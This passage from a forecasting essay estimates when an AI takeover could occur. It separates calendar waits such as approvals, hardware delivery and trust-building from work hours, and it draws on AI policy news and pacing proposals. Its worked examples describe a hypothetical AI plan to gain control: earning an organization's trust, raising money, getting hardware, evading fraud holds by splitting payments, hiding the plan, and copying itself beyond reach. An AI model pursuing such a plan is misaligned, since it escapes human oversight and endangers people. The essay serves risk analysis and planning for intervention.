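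The earlier assumption that an institution might want a ten-year record before it trusts an AI system is weaker when the institution handles many cases. A bank or tax office that handles thousands of requests a day could collect a large record within a week. Rare events require more cases. If none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without a serious reaction. A general who wants to see how an AI system performs in a real nuclear crisis has to wait for one or accept a simulation.

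### Holds that last a fixed time

Handling more cases at once does not shorten a holding period. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than usual while they investigate. Ten payments that each depend on the previous one could therefore take up to 30 extra days.

A three-day hold on a payment is short compared with the months hardware can take, so such holds will rarely determine when a plan ends. They matter more because they give bank staff time to call the account holder and refuse the payment. Splitting the money into smaller payments might avoid suspicion, but it would also give the bank more transactions to examine.

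### Institutions that shorten their own procedures

Governments have begun to remove legal waits so that people can use AI sooner. Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024. The office can agree to adjust how existing rules apply to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it needs the cooperation of the agency that regulates the industry. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that the state wanted to know whether AI could help with a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices.

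Some of the people who would normally oversee such a change had no chance to slow it down. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the head of Utah's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic pilot from the news. Eleven board members asked the state to stop the pilot, but it continued. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA. Utah restored some of the skipped consultation for Nolla's pilot by including members of the licensing board in the planning.

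Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists similar programs in Arizona and Delaware, and describes a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 to let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. In January 2026, the US Defense Department set a goal of being able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release, whereas ordinary military procurement often takes years. The department may not meet this goal, but setting it shows that one of the institutions most important to a catastrophe forecast wants to deploy AI quickly.

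The Utah pilots are weaker evidence about dangerous kinds of authority. Nolla's system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, and Doctronic's cannot renew controlled drugs or injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) would let either side end the 12-month arrangement at any time, for any reason. The state let AI systems start work quickly but has been much slower to let them work without a doctor's approval. An AI system that needed lasting control would have to get through both stages and then keep its permission.

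### Which plans need anyone's approval

A plan needs approvals if it depends on people putting AI systems in charge of part of a government, an army or a power grid. Budgets, contracts, trials and security reviews may all come first, and several may have to happen in order. A forecaster can look up how long the relevant institution usually takes, then check whether it has recently granted exceptions.

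An escaped AI system with stolen money would skip those approvals, but it might still wait for an accomplice to answer, a bank to release a payment or a physical process to finish. A system inside an AI company needs no public agency's permission to use the company's computers. Managers may have to approve new access, but a few people who work closely together can do that in an afternoon.

Some plans that begin inside institutions could also speed up in an emergency. War, or a close race with a rival country, might push a government to hurry, as COVID-19 did in 2020. Officials could then overlap their reviews, pay in advance and accept less evidence that an AI system was safe. A forecast based only on peacetime approval times could therefore date such a plan years too late.

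## Working out a date when some steps are waits

Approval periods, delivery times and the months it takes to earn trust all affect when a plan could finish. The formula from the first section takes the logarithm of the working hours, and these waits have to stay outside that logarithm. The plans and durations in the examples below are illustrative.

### Why waiting does not belong in the logarithm

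Suppose a step takes 40 hours of work, followed by a 90-day wait for a delivery. With a 40-hour horizon, AI systems can already do the work at 50% success, so the true delay is about three months. A forecaster who counts every hour until the delivery gets 2,200 hours, which is 55 times the current horizon, or 5.8 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the formula gives a delay of about 21 months, which is a year and a half too long.

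The same mistake can make a forecast too early. Suppose a plan takes 2,000 hours of work spread over three years. Entering all 26,280 hours in those three years gives a date 34 months away, in September 2029. The capability date depends only on the 2,000 hours of work and is 20 months away. If the plan can't begin until then, it finishes three years later, 56 months from now, in August 2031.

The error changes direction because each extra month of waiting adds less to the logarithm than the month before, but still takes a full month on the calendar. The table shows how much delay the formula adds when a forecaster counts a wait as work.

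| Actual wait | Delay added to 40 hours of work | Delay added to 2,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 28 months | 9 months |
| 3 years | 34 months | 14 months |

For 40 hours of work, the mistake makes the forecast too late if the wait is shorter than about 33 months, and too early if it is longer. For 2,000 hours, that threshold is about six months. The forecast is therefore too late by the most for small tasks with moderate waits, such as placing an order, and too early by the most for long campaigns.

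Counting only 40 hours per week of waiting reduces the first error but doesn't remove it. A 90-day wait then counts as about 510 hours, and the formula still adds nearly 14 months.

The mistaken forecast also changes with news about AI when it shouldn't. If the doubling time halved, the forecast delay for the 40-hour step would fall from 21 months to about ten, but the delivery would still take three months.

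### Scheduling each step

A better method gives every step its own start and end:

start = the later of the step's capability date and the end of the steps it depends on

end = start + (working hours ÷ AI speed) + waiting time

*AI speed* is the number of hours of human work that the system completes per hour. The capability date should use the longest irreducible task in the step. The amount of work has little effect on the second line. For example, a system running continuously at five times human speed would finish 2,000 hours of work in 17 days.

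Suppose the final step of a plan requires the ability to do 2,000-hour tasks, which is currently estimated to be 20 months away. Before that step, the AI system must earn an organization's trust, which takes 12 months from now. It must also raise money, which takes six months, and then obtain hardware, which takes another nine. It can earn trust and raise money at the same time. The table counts months from December 2026.

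| Step | Earliest start | Earliest end | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn trust | 0 | 12 | 8 months |
| Raise money | 0 | 6 | 5 months, shared with hardware |
| Obtain hardware | 6 | 15 | 5 months, shared with money |
| Final step | 20 | 20.5 | None |

Trust and hardware are both ready before the final step can begin, so waiting for them doesn't delay it. The waits total 27 months, and adding them to the capability date would make the forecast more than two years too late. *Slack* is how long a step can slip without delaying the plan. Raising the money and getting the hardware share their slack because one follows the other. If raising the money takes five months longer than planned, the hardware has to arrive on time.

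The waits add no delay only if current systems, or people, can start them now. That is doubtful for raising money, since all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' latest test lost money. If AI systems cannot raise money reliably until month 8, the money arrives in month 14 and the hardware in month 23, so the final step starts three months late. A step with a short list of tasks can therefore delay the plan if AI systems become capable of it late and a long wait follows.

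### Faster progress makes waits matter more

If the capability for the final step arrives in eight months instead of 20, the plan finishes sooner, but it then has to wait seven months for the hardware, which is not ready until month 15. The capability now has seven months of slack, trust has three, and money and hardware have none.

In this example, waits start to matter once the doubling time falls below about 2.7 months. Halving it from 3.6 to 1.8 months brings the capability forward by ten months but the final step by only five. Halving it again would not bring the final step forward at all.

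There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

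The forecasters at the AI Futures Project brought their dates forward because of the assessment. In their update, they all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Neither milestone is the same as a 2,000-hour horizon, but the forecasts make a capability date of August 2027 a serious possibility.

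A forecaster should not simply halve the 3.6-month doubling time in response. Kinniment and colleagues measured publicly available models, and some of the speedup that METR found at Anthropic may already show up in their results. Counting it twice would make the capability date too early.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within six to 12 months. The hardware wait in this example ends in month 15, so a takeover that early would be possible only if the AI system used hardware that was already installed.

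Two people can also agree on the capability date and disagree by decades about when later events will happen. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about an AI catastrophe expect human-level AI very soon but think it will transform the real world very slowly. Cotra suggests asking how many years of progress physical technology would make in one calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work. If the answer were ten, a three-year wait for better manufacturing methods would shrink to less than four months, but a 30-day legal notice would still last 30 days unless someone changed the law.

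### Who starts the waits, and when

If nothing in the example happened until an AI system could carry out the final step, work would start in month 20, when that system became available. The system would then spend 15 months gathering money and hardware and reach the final step in month 35 (November 2029), 15 months later than with an early start.

Faster AI progress with a late start to the waits gives a date of month 23, which is later than the month 20 given by slower progress with an early start. When the waits begin can matter as much as how quickly AI improves, so it is worth estimating separately.

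The latest start that causes no delay is the capability date minus the length of the longest chain of waits. Here that is month 20 minus 15 months, or month 5 (May 2027). If the capability arrives in month 8 instead, the latest start was seven months ago.

Some of the waits may already have begun for other reasons. If a company is building a data center that a later AI system could use, for example, the forecaster should count only the remaining construction time.

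It is less likely that weaker AI systems would start the waits on purpose. They would need to work toward something they could not finish themselves, and the later model would have to continue their plan. They would also be worse at staying hidden. Even a competent early start can put the plan at risk, because it gives people more time to discover it. With the one-year interruption half-life used earlier, a suspicious plan that started now would have a 31% chance of surviving until month 20. One that started in month 5 would have a 42% chance, but any late delivery would then delay the final step.

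A forecaster can reasonably calculate the date twice, once assuming the waits start as early as anyone could plausibly begin them and once assuming they start at the capability date. If the two dates are close, who starts the waits has little effect on the forecast.

### Using ranges instead of single numbers

None of these inputs is known precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's earlier tasks. At the current doubling time, horizons would take 13 months to grow from the low end of that range to the high end.

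A 2.3-fold error in the horizons, which ErnestScribbler considered possible, would move a capability date 4.3 months earlier or later. In the same analysis, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would make the date one to two months earlier.

Some evidence suggests much later dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that the gap between METR's chart and real work inside OpenAI widened between June and October. If the gap stayed at its current size, the capability in the example would arrive around month 38, or later if the gap kept growing.

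The simplest way to use ranges is to calculate the date for several combinations of inputs. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in month 8, 20 or 32, and the hardware in month 9, 15 or 21. Building trust still takes 12 months. The table shows when the final step can begin.

| Capability arrives | Hardware in month 9 | Hardware in month 15 | Hardware in month 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | 12 | 15 | 21 |
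| Month 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Month 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average is month 22.8. Using the average inputs would give month 20. The average of the results is later because a step has to wait for whichever requirement comes last, so a late delivery can cause a delay, but an early one doesn't help if the capability is late.

The waits delay the final step by 2.8 months on average across all nine cases, and by eight months when the capability comes early. They therefore have the largest effect on the chance of an early catastrophe. The chance that the capability exists by month 12 is one in three, but the chance that the final step can begin by then is one in nine. By month 24, both chances are two in three.

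The table also shows that the capability is the input to study further, because it determines the date in five of the nine cases. Hardware determines it in three and trust in one. A forecaster with more steps and wider ranges can use a computer to draw thousands of combinations and count how often each step finishes last.

These averages assume that the inputs are independent, which may be wrong. Rapid AI progress could increase the demand for processors and lengthen the queue. If the earliest capability always came with the slowest delivery, and the latest with the fastest, the average would rise to month 24.3. It would fall to month 21.3 if more capable systems got their hardware sooner, so that early capability came with fast delivery. A careful forecast should try both assumptions.

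### A six-week delay that may cost only days

A recent decision at Anthropic shows how slack can absorb a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay could be extended if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

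The AI Futures Project estimated the effect the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In their model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed, and the run can use those improvements when it starts.

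About 94% of the six weeks is slack on the critical path. Research seems to determine most of the schedule, and one training run can start late without delaying it much. In a strict critical-path schedule, there would be no delay at all until the slack ran out. The few days that aren't slack presumably reflect the help the new model would have given to research if it had been ready sooner. A forecaster who moved the August 2028 capability date to late September because of this news would be overcorrecting.

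A shorter wait can add more delay overall if it recurs. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The table compares the AI Futures Project's estimates for these waits with its estimate for a limit on computing power, from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

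| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months, until the same two milestones |
| At most 15% of computing power for research on capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year until the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI |

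Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They explain that research continues during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay is still longer than a single wait, probably because the rule applies to every new model. Larsen and Dean's proposal has a larger effect because it slows the research itself.

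All these estimates use the AI Futures Project's models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues found that even their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance to the amount of AI-driven acceleration that METR's November estimate implied. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the exact number of days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate of two to three days, since a company can lose a large part of its lead while the date on which dangerous capabilities appear hardly changes. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Because research determines most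 of the schedule, that could slow progress more than the late training run does.

### When it becomes too late to intervene

The arrival date may be a poor guide to when people would have to act to prevent a catastrophe. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that forecasts should aim at the "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day may come years before an AI system controls anything.

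In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer has a superhuman AI that is still contained. Nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. An AI might still take years to conquer the world, but people could no longer prevent it. In another example, AI is not yet very capable except at persuasion, and public debate has become so divided that governments can't be convinced to take the risk seriously. In that case, the point of no return would come before the capability date, so no calculation based on task horizons would reveal it.

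Waits after the capability date can give people time to respond. In the faster version of the example, an AI system can carry out the final step from month 8 but has to wait until month 15 for hardware. If people discover the plan in month 10, they have five months to cancel the hardware order. But if the system has already copied itself to computers that nobody can find, canceling the order may only make it look for another supplier, and those five months would be much less useful to the people trying to stop it.

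The point of no return therefore depends on which response people have in mind, as a commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected. A falling ball passes the point where a weak net could catch it before it passes the point where a strong one could. Kokotajlo's definition does refer to a particular group of people and the influence they have, and the essay allows that they may lose it gradually over several years. A forecaster can make the idea more precise by working backward from each response:

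latest time to begin a response = the time it stops being effective − the time it takes

Responses also involve waits. Suppose the US government needs new money to protect its computer systems, and the protection must be in place before the final step. The example puts that step in March 2028 if AI progress is fast and in August 2028 if the current trend continues. In both cases, the last ordinary federal budget that could help starts on October 1, 2027. The president's request for that budget is due on February 1, 2027, six months before the earlier capability date. Emergency spending could take only weeks, but Congress would first have to recognize the emergency.

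Switching off a developer's computers might take minutes, so this response remains available until the system has a copy elsewhere. A forecast that gave only the takeover date in *AI 2027* would suggest that people had two and a half years from December 2027 to stop Agent-5, even though their best opportunity might be over within months.
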